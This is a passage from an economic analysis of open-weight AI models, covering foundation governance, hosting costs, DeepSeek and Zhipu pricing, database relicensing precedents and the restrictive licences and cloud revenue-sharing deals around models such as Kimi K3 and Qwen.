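Companies still compete for influence over vLLM by employing the people who write it. Red Hat bought Neural Magic, one of the main contributors, in early 2025, and a year later several of vLLM's creators raised $150 million for their own company, Inferact. Google's *Adapting open source practices to an AI-first world* (2026) lists vLLM among the projects with the most contributors from Alphabet in 2025. With several large companies involved, vLLM looks more like Kubernetes than PyTorch. But Inferact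 has to earn money from software that anyone can get for free, so it may be tempted to keep the best improvements for paying customers.

The Agentic AI Foundation looks after shared software for AI agents. The Linux Foundation launched it on 9 December 2025 with three projects:

- the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, a common format in which an AI application can find out what an outside tool offers and send it requests
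- AGENTS.md, from OpenAI, a standard file for telling coding agents how to work on a project
- goose, from the payments company Block, an open agent program

The Agentic AI Foundation's eight top-level members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the Linux Foundation (2025). In February 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation added 18 gold and 79 silver members, including Huawei and JPMorgan Chase, and named David Nalley of Amazon Web Services as chair of its board.

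The board decides on the budget, new members and new projects, but not on what goes into MCP. The Model Context Protocol project told users in *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* that the same maintainers would stay in charge and little would change. David Soria Parra, who created MCP with a colleague at Anthropic, was still a lead maintainer at the handover, and the project's rules let lead maintainers veto the decisions of those below them. Anthropic therefore gave away the name and legal ownership but kept a good deal of informal control.

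This is less worrying than it would be for PyTorch. MCP is mainly a set of rules for exchanging messages, so a large AI company could adopt different rules and write a program to translate between the two. Anthropic also gains little from the protocol if OpenAI, Google and Microsoft stop using it. Small companies that have built dozens of MCP connections are more exposed, because they would have to follow whatever the large ones agreed on.

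### Why no foundation governs a leading model

Companies often donate AI software to foundations. *The Business of Open-Sourcing Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2025) examines 43 such donations to the Linux Foundation alone. But no foundation decides how the next Kimi, Qwen or DeepSeek is trained. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) observes that authority over the design and release of open systems stays concentrated among their creators.

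Handing a finished model over to a foundation would achieve very little. The foundation would own a file that anyone can already download, and perhaps the rights to its name. The maker would still have everything it needs to train the next version, and could release it under another name.

To have real control over open-weight models, a foundation would have to pay for training runs, and that cost is much harder to share than the cost of programming. Companies add to Kubernetes or PyTorch a little at a time, and each mostly pays for what it needs. If AMD wants PyTorch to work well on its chips, it can't wait for Nvidia to do that work. A training run, however, requires a large sum in advance, and the resulting model is equally useful to those who didn't pay.

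Suppose a model costs $300 million to train and would be worth $50 million to each of ten companies. If all ten pay, each spends $30 million and comes out $20 million ahead. But a company that refuses gets the full $50 million for nothing as long as the others go on. A company that pays gains only if

C / m < B

where C is the cost of training, m is the number of companies that pay and B is what the model is worth to each. If five of the ten refuse, the others would have to pay $60 million each for something worth $50 million, and nobody trains the model. A single sponsor with a large enough complement to sell avoids this problem by paying for everything itself, but then it will also want to make the decisions.

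The theory behind the PyTorch study supports the same conclusion. Under that theory, control should go to the party whose investment adds the most value, which for Kimi K3 is clearly Moonshot. If a board of hosting companies had been able to vote on Moonshot's releases, it would probably have eliminated the twelve days in which only Moonshot sold Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot would then have had less reason to train the model.

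A jointly governed model is still possible. In 2022 BigScience, a collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, on a French public supercomputer, but it never trained a larger successor. Governments could pay for a series of models, much as France has paid for work on scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library. Companies could also agree to fund several generations in advance and get each model a few months before everybody else. That would reduce the incentive to let others pay, but the newest model would be temporarily closed.

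Some of this work doesn't require a training budget. Moonshot already publishes a test of how faithfully other companies host its models. A foundation could run such tests for every major open-weight model, as CNCF does for Kubernetes, so that hosts wouldn't depend on a competitor's approval.

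## Hosting and computing power

Kubernetes is governed by a foundation and no single company controls it, but the foundation's rules don't affect who earns money from it. Anyone may install it for free, yet most companies pay a cloud firm to run it. Users of open-weight models have even more reason to pay a cloud firm, because the machines these models need are much more expensive.

### Managed Kubernetes

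A company that runs Kubernetes itself needs machines for the control software, which decides where each program runs and keeps a record of the whole system. Its engineers have to back up that record, replace failed machines and install new versions, which come out about three times a year. With a managed service, the cloud firm does this work.

Amazon charges 10 cents an hour for managing one group of machines, or about $73 a month. The customer also rents the machines themselves. Twenty servers at 20 cents an hour cost

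20 × $0.20 × 730 hours = $2,920 a month

so the fee for Kubernetes is only about 2% of the bill. Amazon earns its money from the servers, which are a complement of the free software.

In 2021 the monitoring company Datadog found that nearly 90% of its customers that used Kubernetes used a managed service. In a CNCF survey from the same year, 39% of respondents used Amazon's service and 23% used Microsoft's. Google started Kubernetes but has the smallest of the three clouds. Synergy Research Group estimated Google's share of the world cloud market at about 13% in mid-2025, compared with 30% for Amazon and 20% for Microsoft.

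Google had hoped Kubernetes would win customers from Amazon by making programs easy to move between clouds. Amazon first promoted its own container system and didn't open its managed Kubernetes service until June 2018. By then, many Amazon customers had installed Kubernetes themselves on Amazon's servers. Their data was already there and their staff were trained to use Amazon's cloud, so once Amazon supported the software they wanted, they had one less reason to leave.

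Kubernetes makes only part of a customer's system portable.

| Part of the system | What happens in a move to another cloud |
|---|---|
| Packaged programs | They normally run unchanged |
| Kubernetes settings | Most still work, except those that refer to one cloud's storage or network |
| Identity and permissions | Engineers rewrite the rules for the new cloud and check them again |
| Storage | The customer copies its data to new disks and databases |
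| Networking | Engineers rebuild private connections, firewalls and traffic routing |

Cloud providers also charge for moving data out. At Amazon's list prices, which start at 9 cents a gigabyte and fall with volume, sending out 100 terabytes costs about $7,800. Since 2024 all three firms have waived this fee for customers who leave completely, and EU law bans switching charges from January 2027. Paying engineers to make the move costs more than the transfer fees. In 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that fewer than 1% of cloud customers change provider in a year, although some presumably stay because they are satisfied.

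### From a download to a working service

To run a model, a user must fit its downloaded weights into the memory of one or more chips. A serving program such as vLLM then divides the weights among the chips and handles users' requests. A business also needs accounts, permissions, billing, logs and spare machines.

Cloud firms sell hosting and computing power for open-weight models, as they do for Kubernetes. For example, Microsoft's customers can use Kimi K3, a model made by Moonshot AI, through Microsoft's AI platform, Foundry. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026), Microsoft handles purchasing, identity, billing and governance, while the hosting company Fireworks supplies the software and chips that run the model.

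The memory that the weights take up is simply

memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

and each request in progress needs some more, depending on the length of its text.

| Model | Number of weights | Memory for the weights | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 4 GB at half a byte each | A laptop with 16 GB |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 142 GB at half a byte each, 284 GB at one byte | One or two Nvidia B200 chips, with 180 GB each |
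| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | About 1,560 GB | At least eight Nvidia GB300 chips, with 288 GB each |

Kimi K3 takes up a little more than half a byte per weight because Moonshot stores some parts more precisely. Eight GB300s have 8 × 288 = 2,304 GB of memory, which leaves 744 GB for requests once the model is loaded. Eight B200s have only 1,440 GB, so the model doesn't fit and a host needs sixteen.

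vLLM's *Kimi K3* guide gives eight GB300s as the minimum and advises using several such machines for real traffic. Moonshot itself recommends 64 or more chips, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. The cloud company Vultr rents out B200s from $3.50 an hour each (Vultr's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813*). At that price sixteen cost about $41,000 a month and 64 cost about $164,000.

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights but uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, so it does far less arithmetic than if it used them all. All the weights still have to stay in memory, because the next token may require different ones.

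### Why busy machines are cheaper

To produce a token, a chip has to read the weights it needs from memory, and one reading can serve many users at once. A busy machine therefore produces far more tokens for the same rent:

cost per million tokens = hourly rent × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second)

The weights of DeepSeek's V4-Pro fill 893 GB, according to Willison's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (2026). They fit on eight B200 GPUs, which together cost $28 an hour. A million tokens cost $156 if one person uses the machine at 50 tokens a second, but 78 cents if hundreds of people share it and it produces 10,000 tokens a second.

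DeepSeek's highest price for a million output tokens is $3.96. To match that price, the machine would have to produce about 2,000 tokens a second around the clock, or about forty continuous streams at 50 tokens a second each. The speeds are assumptions, and the calculation excludes the work of processing users' prompts. Still, a company with twenty employees who occasionally use a large model will almost always save money by paying a host. Running the model in-house makes sense mainly for companies with heavy, steady use or with data that can't leave their premises.

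### Why teams don't put open models into production

In *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%*, the research firm SlashData reports on a survey it ran with Mozilla in May 2026. The survey covered 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. More of them used open models (79%) than closed ones (71%), but only 51% of those using open models had them in production, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

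The production rate for closed models was 54% at small businesses and 73% at large enterprises, but for open models it was only slightly higher at large enterprises (57%) than at small businesses (53%). SlashData concludes that companies can't solve the problem with money alone and that the tools for running open models need to improve.

The reasons developers gave only partly fit this. In Mozilla's breakdown of the difficulties with open models, 27% named high infrastructure or computing costs, the most common answer. Another 26% named security, privacy or compliance, 24% maintenance, and 23% the complexity of deployment. Only 17% complained about the models' performance. So money matters, even if large companies are no better at solving the problem. Large companies may also have stricter security reviews, which would limit their use of open models whatever tools were available.

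A hosting company takes over most of this work. The survey predates the release of Kimi K3, which few companies could run themselves, so demand for hosting has probably grown since.

### Who serves open models

OpenRouter's *DeepSeek* page for V4-Pro lists 17 companies serving the model in November 2026, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepInfra. Some offered it at more than one speed or price, for a total of 21 standard listings. The most popular listing handled 22% of the tokens, and the top three together handled 54%. Output prices ranged from $0.75, after a large discount, to $5.94 per million tokens.

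The most popular listing charged $5 for output, which was not the lowest price, but it charged only 25 cents for input and was the fastest, at 105 tokens a second. Low input prices matter to users of AI agents because an agent resends its long history to the model at every step.

No host of V4-Pro has the kind of bottleneck that capture requires, since customers can easily switch to another host. But OpenRouter's customers like to compare hosts, while large companies tend to buy from the cloud they already use. Reuters' *China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026) describes the major clouds as the main route to these companies, which is why Moonshot wants a share of what the clouds earn from K3. Amazon gained from Kubernetes in the same way, which depends more on owning the customer relationship than on running the model well.

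Independent hosts, which compete to sell the same weights, seem to be in a weaker position. SiliconFlow, the largest independent seller of model access in China, had revenue of only about $7.7 million in 2025, according to Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026).

### DeepSeek's price rise

On 13 August 2026 DeepSeek published the weights of the finished V4-Pro under the MIT licence and announced much higher prices for using the model through its own service. The last column of the table gives the monthly cost of 150 million input and 30 million output tokens, calculated from prices in Codersera's *DeepSeek V4-Pro 75% Price Cut Goes Permanent* (2026) and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*.

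| DeepSeek's price for V4-Pro in 2026 | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch in April | $1.74 | $3.48 | $365 |
| After a discount that became permanent in May | $0.435 | $0.87 | $91 |
| From 16 August, off-peak | $0.66 | $1.98 | $158 |
| From 16 August, peak | $1.32 | $3.96 | $317 |

Even the peak price is below the launch price for this mix of tokens, so DeepSeek mostly withdrew a discount. Peak hours cover only 35 of the 168 hours in a week, during the Chinese working day, and American customers mostly pay the off-peak rate. The price of cached input, which is text the server has already processed and can reuse, rose the most, by 1,100% (Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026)), and this again affects agents most.

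DeepSeek said it raised prices "to allocate resources more reasonably" (Rai, 2026, *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times*), in other words, to spread demand for its limited computing power more evenly over the day. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to want more income.

The free licence lets customers leave, but that protects them from a price rise only if somebody else can run the model as cheaply. In June nobody else matched DeepSeek's price. TokenMonopoly's *Best value DeepSeek V4 Pro API providers* compared 15 hosts on the same monthly workload. DeepSeek charged $91, the next cheapest host, Baidu, charged $160, and the most expensive charged $833.

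DeepSeek designs its models and serving software together, and it has enough customers to keep its machines busy. Huxiu quotes leaked minutes of an investor meeting in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, claimed that other companies could not match its costs. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* recounts that DeepSeek had published figures for its R1 model in early 2025 that implied a profit of 545% on the cost of running it. That is about 84% of revenue, but the calculation was partly theoretical because it counted every token at full price, including those DeepSeek gave away or discounted.

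Low prices alone don't prove low costs, since DeepSeek may have accepted a loss to win customers. Its advantage had also shrunk by November. The cheapest undiscounted listing for V4-Pro on OpenRouter came to $139 for the same workload, less than DeepSeek's off-peak price. The difference was much larger for the smaller V4-Flash, for which overfeed.news' *DeepSeek AI Updates Pricing for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 Amid Official Release* (2026) recorded an OpenRouter price of 6 cents for input and 18 cents for output, about a quarter of DeepSeek's off-peak list price.

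The free weights therefore limited what DeepSeek could charge, but only after a few months and only for customers willing to change hosts. Nearly half of the V4-Pro listings still listed output at $3.96, the same as DeepSeek's peak price. Many hosts apparently use the maker's price as a guide, so they can also earn more when the maker raises its price.

Liang did not expect any model company to keep very high profits. In an unconfirmed transcript of the same meeting, published by The Low Down as *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, he predicted that companies that controlled their costs well would earn "a bit more" than the rest. He also thought that selling access could support DeepSeek as a listed company if technical progress stopped.

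### Zhipu's price rise

The Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai) also publishes its main GLM models under the MIT licence. Huxiu reports that Zhipu raised its prices for model access by 83% in the first quarter of 2026 and that use still rose by 400%. If the mix of services customers bought had stayed the same, Zhipu's income from access would have risen to about nine times what it was before (1.83 × 5).

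This shows that a company can raise prices sharply for a while even though its weights are free. Customers may still be sensitive to price. Demand for coding agents was growing quickly and Zhipu was improving its models, so use might have grown even more at the old price.

In 2025 Zhipu earned 534 million yuan, or 74% of its revenue, by installing models on customers' own machines, and 190 million yuan by selling access online. Its customers evidently found installation hard enough to pay for, which fits the survey of developers.

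### Nvidia, CUDA and the alternatives

Most hosts depend on both Nvidia's chips and CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming them. CUDA is free to use, but Nvidia designed it only for its own chips. Programmers have been writing fast routines for CUDA since 2007, and AI frameworks usually support it first. Running a model on another company's chips requires a replacement for every CUDA routine the model uses. CUDA is therefore a closed layer that most open models rely on, much as Android apps rely on Google Play Services.

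This matters less for hosting than for research. A researcher may try a new model design every week, but a host runs a few popular models millions of times. Once engineers have made Kimi K3 work well on AMD's chips, every host that uses vLLM can benefit.

Support for AMD chips has made good progress. According to vLLM's guide, K3 runs on eight of AMD's MI355X or MI350X chips, the same number as for Nvidia's GB300. But the AMD version released with the model lacked fixes that the faster setup needs, and some improvements arrived only in mid-September, seven weeks after the weights. The guide also warns that one combination of AMD settings can corrupt the model's output without producing an error message. A bank may well decide to pay more for Nvidia chips to avoid that risk.

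Huawei's Ascend chips also supported K3 from its first day, as DIGITIMES's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 secures Day 0 support from Alibaba Cloud* (2026) reports. This matters in China because American export controls restrict the supply of Nvidia's best chips. DeepSeek had linked V4-Pro's price to this shortage and suggested the price could fall once Huawei delivered more of its new Ascend 950 machines in late 2026, according to The AI Track's *DeepSeek V4 Pro Price Cut Made Permanent At 75%*. Instead, DeepSeek raised its prices in August.

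In the leaked minutes, Liang predicted that CUDA's advantage would erode. ChinaTalk reports that Huawei had allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to DeepSeek, but that Liang said the main reason for buying them was to support Chinese hardware. He apparently did not yet prefer them to Nvidia's chips.

Competition from AMD and Huawei should limit how much Nvidia can charge hosts, but computing power is still harder to copy than software. A Chinese host that moves from Nvidia to Huawei still depends on one supplier.

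### Do small models avoid the problem?

People can avoid both hosts and data-centre chips by running a small model on their own computer. A model with 8 billion weights that takes up 4 GB can produce up to 25 tokens a second on a laptop that can read 100 GB from memory each second. That is fast enough for one person, who pays only for electricity once they own the laptop.

Many jobs don't need a more capable model. Dhruv Amin, co-founder of the app-building company Anything, told Gillin that "most agent work isn't hard". Dheeraj Pandey, who runs the business-software company DevRev, said that open-weight models do almost as well as the leading closed ones on his company's test of business tasks. Both men sell products built on AI models and benefit when models are cheap, but their point about routine work is reasonable.

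Usage figures depend on what one counts. In 2025 Loïck Bourdois analysed downloads from the 50 most downloaded organisations on Hugging Face and found that about 92% were of models with fewer than a billion weights. Many of these models sort text or help with searches and can't hold a conversation. Automated systems also download the same files repeatedly, so downloads are a poor measure of how much work the models do.

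In paid traffic, by contrast, DeepSeek became the most requested model maker on OpenRouter in August 2026, by Mozilla's figures, and eight of the ten models with the most tokens that month had open weights. Even V4-Flash, the smaller of DeepSeek's two main models at the time, has 284 billion weights (Doubleword's *DeepSeek V4 Flash*). OpenRouter can't count what people run on their own machines, so nobody can add paid and local use together.

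Small models are also less capable. In September, Mozilla found that the best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the leader on Artificial Analysis' index, and the best one that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. A company that uses a model to sort emails can probably accept this gap and do without a host, but that will be much harder for a company that wants an agent to work on its software for several hours.

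## Changing the licence: from databases to open-weight models

DeepSeek's MIT licence lets any hosting company sell access to the model and keep all the money. Several other model makers now want a share, so they have attached stricter terms to their newest models. The companies behind some widely used databases began doing much the same in 2018, and their experience suggests what a new licence can and can't achieve.

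### Who can relicense a project

The copyright in a program belongs to the people who wrote it, or to their employers, so a project with 500 contributors can have hundreds of owners. A company that wants to release the next version on stricter terms needs the right to use everybody's code on those terms.

Many companies obtain that right by having contributors sign an agreement first. Some agreements transfer the copyright to the company, while others let contributors keep it but allow the company to release their work under any licence. A permissive licence has much the same effect without an agreement, because it lets anyone put the code into a product with stricter terms. Copyleft code without such an agreement is very hard to relicense. Thousands of people and companies own parts of Linux, for example, and nobody could realistically get permission from all of them.

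Versions already released stay open. The Apache licence grants rights irrevocably, and lawyers generally read the MIT and BSD licences the same way, provided that users keep to the terms. But the company may stop fixing security holes in the last open version, so someone else eventually has to take over that work.

### From MongoDB to Redis

MongoDB already used the Affero GPL, under which hosting companies also have to share their changes. It complained that some cloud firms, particularly in Asia, were selling its database as a service and testing the limits of the licence. The Affero GPL doesn't cover the separate tools for backup, monitoring and billing that a cloud firm builds around a database. In October 2018 MongoDB replaced the licence with the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which requires anyone selling the database as a service to publish the code of everything used to run that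 service. Large cloud firms were unlikely to do that, so in practice the SSPL bans them from selling MongoDB as a service.

Amazon responded in January 2019 with DocumentDB, its own database, which accepts many of the same commands as MongoDB. Alibaba instead signed an agreement with MongoDB in October that year to sell an authorised version of its database.

Elastic's complaint was about Amazon, which had sold a hosted version of Elasticsearch, Elastic's software for searching text and computer logs, since 2015. Amazon called it Amazon Elasticsearch Service, and Elastic sued over the name in 2019. In January 2021 Elastic announced that new versions would move from the Apache licence to a choice of the SSPL or its own Elastic License, which forbids selling the software as a managed service. Amazon announced a fork a week later, named it OpenSearch and renamed its service to match.

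HashiCorp makes Terraform, a program that sets up the servers and networks engineers describe in a text file. In August 2023 HashiCorp adopted the Business Source License, which forbids use in products that compete with its own but makes each version open after four years. The change most affected smaller companies, such as Spacelift and env0, that sold services built on Terraform. Within weeks they started a fork, which joined the Linux Foundation as OpenTofu.

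Redis keeps data in a computer's memory so that programs can fetch it quickly. The company of the same name stopped releasing it under the permissive BSD licence in March 2024, again because cloud firms were selling hosted versions. Eight days later the Linux Foundation launched Valkey, a fork backed by Amazon, Google and Oracle. Several long-standing Redis developers joined it. Microsoft stayed with Redis under a commercial agreement.

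| Project | Old licence | What allowed the change | New terms | Main fork | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, 2018 | Affero GPL | Contributor agreement | SSPL | None | None |
| Elasticsearch, 2021 | Apache 2.0 | Permissive licence and contributor agreement | SSPL or Elastic License | OpenSearch | Affero GPL added in 2024 |
| Terraform, 2023 | Mozilla Public License | Contributor agreement | Business Source License | OpenTofu | None |
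| Redis, 2024 | BSD | Permissive licence | SSPL or Redis's own licence | Valkey | Affero GPL added in 2025 |

Elastic and Redis have since partly returned to open source by releasing their software under the Affero GPL. This is an open source licence, but it places more obligations on hosts than the old permissive licences did, and Elastic's paid features remain outside it. Elastic's founder, Shay Banon, argued that the earlier, stricter licence had worked because Amazon was now committed to its own fork and customers no longer confused the two products. Redis also said it had achieved its aim of making Amazon and Google maintain their own version, but admitted that the move to a stricter licence had damaged its relations with developers.

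### What relicensing did to revenue, contributors and users

In a 2024 article, Rachel Stephens of the analyst firm RedMonk examined the finances of companies that had relicensed and found no clear sign that a new licence had made revenue grow faster or raised a company's market value. The companies' published results, shown in the table, support her finding. The table omits Redis because it is privately owned.

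| Company | Revenue growth in the year before | In the year of the change | In the year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | 52% | 61% | 58% |
| Elastic | 57% | 42% | 42% |
| HashiCorp | 48% | 23% | 15–19% in the first three quarters |

MongoDB did well, but it was also moving customers to its hosted service, Atlas, during these years. HashiCorp's growth had begun to slow before it changed the licence, as growth did at many software companies when interest rates rose. Growth also tends to slow as a company gets bigger. We can't tell from the figures how the companies would have done under their old licences, so relicensing may have helped them. But if it had transformed their businesses, one would expect to see some sign of that in at least two of the three.

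The effect on contributors depended on who had written the code. Dawn Foster, who studies open source communities at the CHAOSS project, compared the employers of contributors to Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis with those of contributors to the three forks. Elastic and HashiCorp employees wrote nearly all the code both before and after the change, so those companies had few outside contributors to lose. Redis had many, but Foster found no regular outside contributors after the change. The forks drew on a wider mix of companies than the originals, especially the forks that started under a neutral foundation. OpenSearch was mostly Amazon's work until the Linux Foundation took it over in 2024.

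Users moved more slowly than contributors. Percona, which sells support for Valkey and therefore has an interest in the result, found in a 2024 survey that about three-quarters of Redis users were considering, testing or already using Valkey. That figure includes users who were only considering it and might never switch. Amazon gave its customers a reason to switch by charging 20% less for Valkey than for Redis on its standard caching service. Even so, Elasticsearch and Redis were well ahead of their forks in 2025 in the DB-Engines ranking, which counts signs of attention such as searches, job advertisements and online discussion, and so may lag behind what companies run.

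### Who was capturing whom

The database companies had a reasonable complaint. They paid most of the programmers who wrote the software, while Amazon could sell it to customers who already had accounts and data there. As the free software improved, Amazon earned more from servers. In Elastic's case, Amazon also used the product's name.

But Amazon was doing what the licence allowed, and the companies had chosen that licence because it helped their software spread. In 2019 Amazon also accused Elastic of mixing closed and open code in a way that made it hard for developers to tell what they were free to use.

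Redis had the weakest case of the four, because its competitors had done much of the work on the program whose licence it was changing. The company began in 2011 by selling a hosted version of a program that Salvatore Sanfilippo had written and given away, and it hired him only in 2015. The news site LWN counted the changes made since version 7.0 and attributed about a quarter to an employee of the Chinese company Tencent and only about a fifth to Redis itself. An Amazon engineer also helped run the project.

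Under the three tests of capture, the database companies had control rights, through the trademark and the power to relicense, and they used them against people who depended on the software. The cloud firms' relationship with customers gave them a bottleneck, which they used to collect income. The database companies' control was easier to avoid than that bottleneck, at least for anyone who could afford a fork. Amazon replaced Elastic's control with its own and kept its customers. A small company that used Elasticsearch in its product could choose between two sponsors but had little influence over either.

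### How model licences tightened

A model maker can relicense more easily than a database company because outsiders haven't written any part of the weights. It can also put a new licence on its next model instead of changing the terms of an existing project.

Meta set the first well-known limit in July 2023. The Llama 2 licence required companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users at the model's release to ask Meta's permission to use it. This affected only a few very large companies, and a start-up that passed the limit later did not need permission. That month, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Meta should get a share of the revenue if firms like Microsoft, Amazon or Google resold Llama. A court filing made public in 2025 showed that Meta had revenue-sharing agreements with some hosts, which the filing did not name.

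An early Alibaba Cloud licence, the *Qwen LICENSE AGREEMENT*, also required permission for commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users. Alibaba later released many Qwen models under Apache 2.0 to attract developers, then brought restrictions back for its strongest model in 2026, as Huxiu recounts.

At first, Moonshot AI (2025) added only one condition to the MIT licence. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue had to display the name of the model, Kimi K2. AWS's *Moonshot AI* page lists two models from the K2 series on Amazon's Bedrock service, and Microsoft (2026) added a third to its own platform in April 2026. Moonshot then released Kimi K3 for download on 27 July 2026 under a new licence. Willison (2026) observed that the new licence is no longer described as a modified MIT licence.

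Moonshot AI's K3 licence keeps the rule about displaying the name and adds one for companies with a "Model as a Service" business, meaning they give others access to a language model with meaningful control over its inputs, settings or training data. Such a company must reach an agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates together had more than $20 million in revenue over any twelve months.

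The words "any commercial purpose" make this clause broad. Amazon sells access to models through Bedrock, so it would need Moonshot's agreement even to build K3 into a shopping assistant. The licence exempts purely internal use and any use through Moonshot's own products or "certified inference partners", whose customers also don't have to display the K3 name. Certification is therefore worth something to a host, as Google's approval was to phone makers.

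MiniMax, another Chinese developer, loosened its licence instead. Its M2.7 model, released in April 2026, required written permission for any commercial use. It released M3 two months later. According to Huxiu, M3's licence only requires a company whose commercial product has up to $20 million in annual revenue to label the product and notify MiniMax once, while products with higher revenue need permission.

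Alibaba's licence for Qwen3.8-Max covers the sale of model access and also "AI work assistants", meaning products mainly for coding or office work. In both cases, a company needs a separate licence if its revenue exceeds $50 million over twelve months. Alibaba sells such assistants itself, as Qoder and QwenWork. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B stayed under Apache 2.0. Alibaba evidently wants developers to start with the small model and large competitors to pay for the big one.

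Alibaba tightened its terms again on 26 August with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an experimental preview of its next design. The licence, written by Qwen, sets no minimum revenue, so even two people starting a coding assistant need permission before they sell it. A translation tool, a shopping assistant, or an AI feature inside a product with another main purpose does not count as a work assistant.

The ban on competing products resembles HashiCorp's, but HashiCorp's versions become open after four years, whereas the K3 and Flash-Next licences set no such date. Some limits on weights have little to do with income. MiniMax's video model H3 excludes users in the United States, the European Union, Britain and South Korea unless they get separate permission. Huxiu reports that the company attributed the American exclusion to a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios, and the EU and British exclusions mainly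 to changing regulation.

### What each threshold counts

The headline figures are a poor guide to who has to pay, because the licences count different things. M3 counts the revenue of the product that uses the model. K3 and Qwen3.8-Max count everything the company and its affiliates earn, even if none of it comes from AI. Flash-Next's terms depend only on the type of business. The table applies the four licences to some invented companies.

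| Company | MiniMax M3 | Kimi K3 | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host with $19 million in revenue, all from this model | Label and notice | Free | Free | Permission |
| Host with $30 million in revenue, $5 million of it from this model | Label and notice | Permission | Free | Permission |
| Cloud firm with $10 billion in revenue that has just begun to offer this model | Label and notice | Permission | Permission | Permission |
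| Maker of a coding assistant with $60 million in revenue that sells no model access | Permission | Free | Permission | Permission |
| Maker of a translation app with $60 million in revenue that sells no model access | Permission | Free | Free | Free |

K3's terms require a cloud firm to negotiate before its first sale but let a specialist host earn almost $20 million from the model without paying. They fit the complaint about large cloud firms better than MongoDB's SSPL, which applied to hosts of every size. Meta used the same $20 million figure for Muse Spark Open in October.

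Interconnected calls the K3 threshold "comically low" because almost all cloud platforms that resell models already exceed it. Huxiu points out that China's largest independent seller of model access is well below it, so within China the clause mainly affects large companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance (through its cloud business, Volcano Engine). The two judgments are compatible because they concern different markets.

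K3's threshold also creates a cliff. A host with $19.9 million in revenue owes nothing, but at $20.1 million it has to negotiate over all its commercial use of the model. Huxiu compares the new licences to the one for Epic's Unreal Engine, which game developers can use for free until a game earns $1 million. Epic takes a royalty only on revenue above that amount, which makes growth much less risky for the developer. K3's licence doesn't set a fee or guarantee that Moonshot will agree to one.

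### Moonshot's talks with the cloud firms

In August 2026 Reuters reported that Moonshot was negotiating with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of what they earned from services related to K3. The talks were at an early stage. One source said the parties still had to settle how to split the revenue, what data Moonshot could see, and how it could check the number of tokens sold. Moonshot can't count the tokens itself because the host runs the model on its own machines.

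American politics added to the uncertainty. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said he might put Moonshot on a trade blacklist, and US officials accused the company of copying from an Anthropic model and illegally acquiring Nvidia chips. Moonshot denied that K3 owed its performance to copying.

Moonshot already had agreements with smaller companies. The Chinese IT firm Chinasoft disclosed one in July, and the head of the American cloud company DigitalOcean confirmed another. DigitalOcean gets help running the model and early access to the next one, according to Huxiu. These benefits are useful for Moonshot to sell because their value doesn't depend on whether the licence would stand up in court. A host that refuses to pay can still download the weights later, but it may lose customers to hosts that had the model from the first day.

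Amazon added K3 to Bedrock in September. 吕 (2026), in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地*, reports that the revenue sharing had taken effect and that Moonshot's share depends on how much customers use the model. Alibaba's cloud reportedly had a similar arrangement. Microsoft followed on 5 November with Kimi K3.1 Pro. 观点新媒体's *月之暗面Kimi K3.1 Pro登陆微软Foundry 上下文窗口达100万token* (2026) describes it as the first open-weight model on Microsoft's cloud with revenue sharing, and Microsoft as the second of the leading global cloud firms to sign up. Google had evidently not yet done so.

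Neither report gives the percentage, and Microsoft (2026) did not mention revenue sharing in its announcement. Microsoft's published prices, $2.30 per million input tokens and $11.50 per million output tokens, are both exactly 15% above Moonshot's. A 15% markup would cover a fee of 13%, since 1 − 1/1.15 = 0.13. If Moonshot gets 30%, Microsoft keeps about 80% of Moonshot's list price (0.7 × 1.15 = 0.805) and has to pay for computing power out of that. But Microsoft may have set its prices for other reasons.

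Moonshot has therefore persuaded at least two of the three firms to pay for something they could once host for free. MongoDB's agreement with Alibaba was an early example of this. The sums involved remain unclear. Huxiu judged in August that the new licences had so far created an opportunity to negotiate but no significant income in company accounts. The reported deals came too late to be included in that judgment.

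### How large the fee can be

The price of the best free alternative limits what a model maker can charge a host. Suppose a host can sell a million tokens from an MIT-licensed model for p, or the same number from K3 for P. Both cost c to produce, and Moonshot takes a share f of the revenue from K3. The host earns the same from either model if

(1 − f) × P − c = p − c

which means that

P = p / (1 − f)

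With a 30% fee, P is p / 0.7, or about 1.43p, so a host has to sell K3 for about 43% more than the free model to earn as much from each unit.

For example, if a host sells the free model for $10 and spends $6 running it, the host earns $4. If K3 costs the same to run but carries a fee of 30% of revenue, the host would have to charge $14.29 to keep $10 after the fee and earn the same $4. At a price of $10, the host would keep $7 after the fee and earn $1, so the fee would take 75% of its profit.

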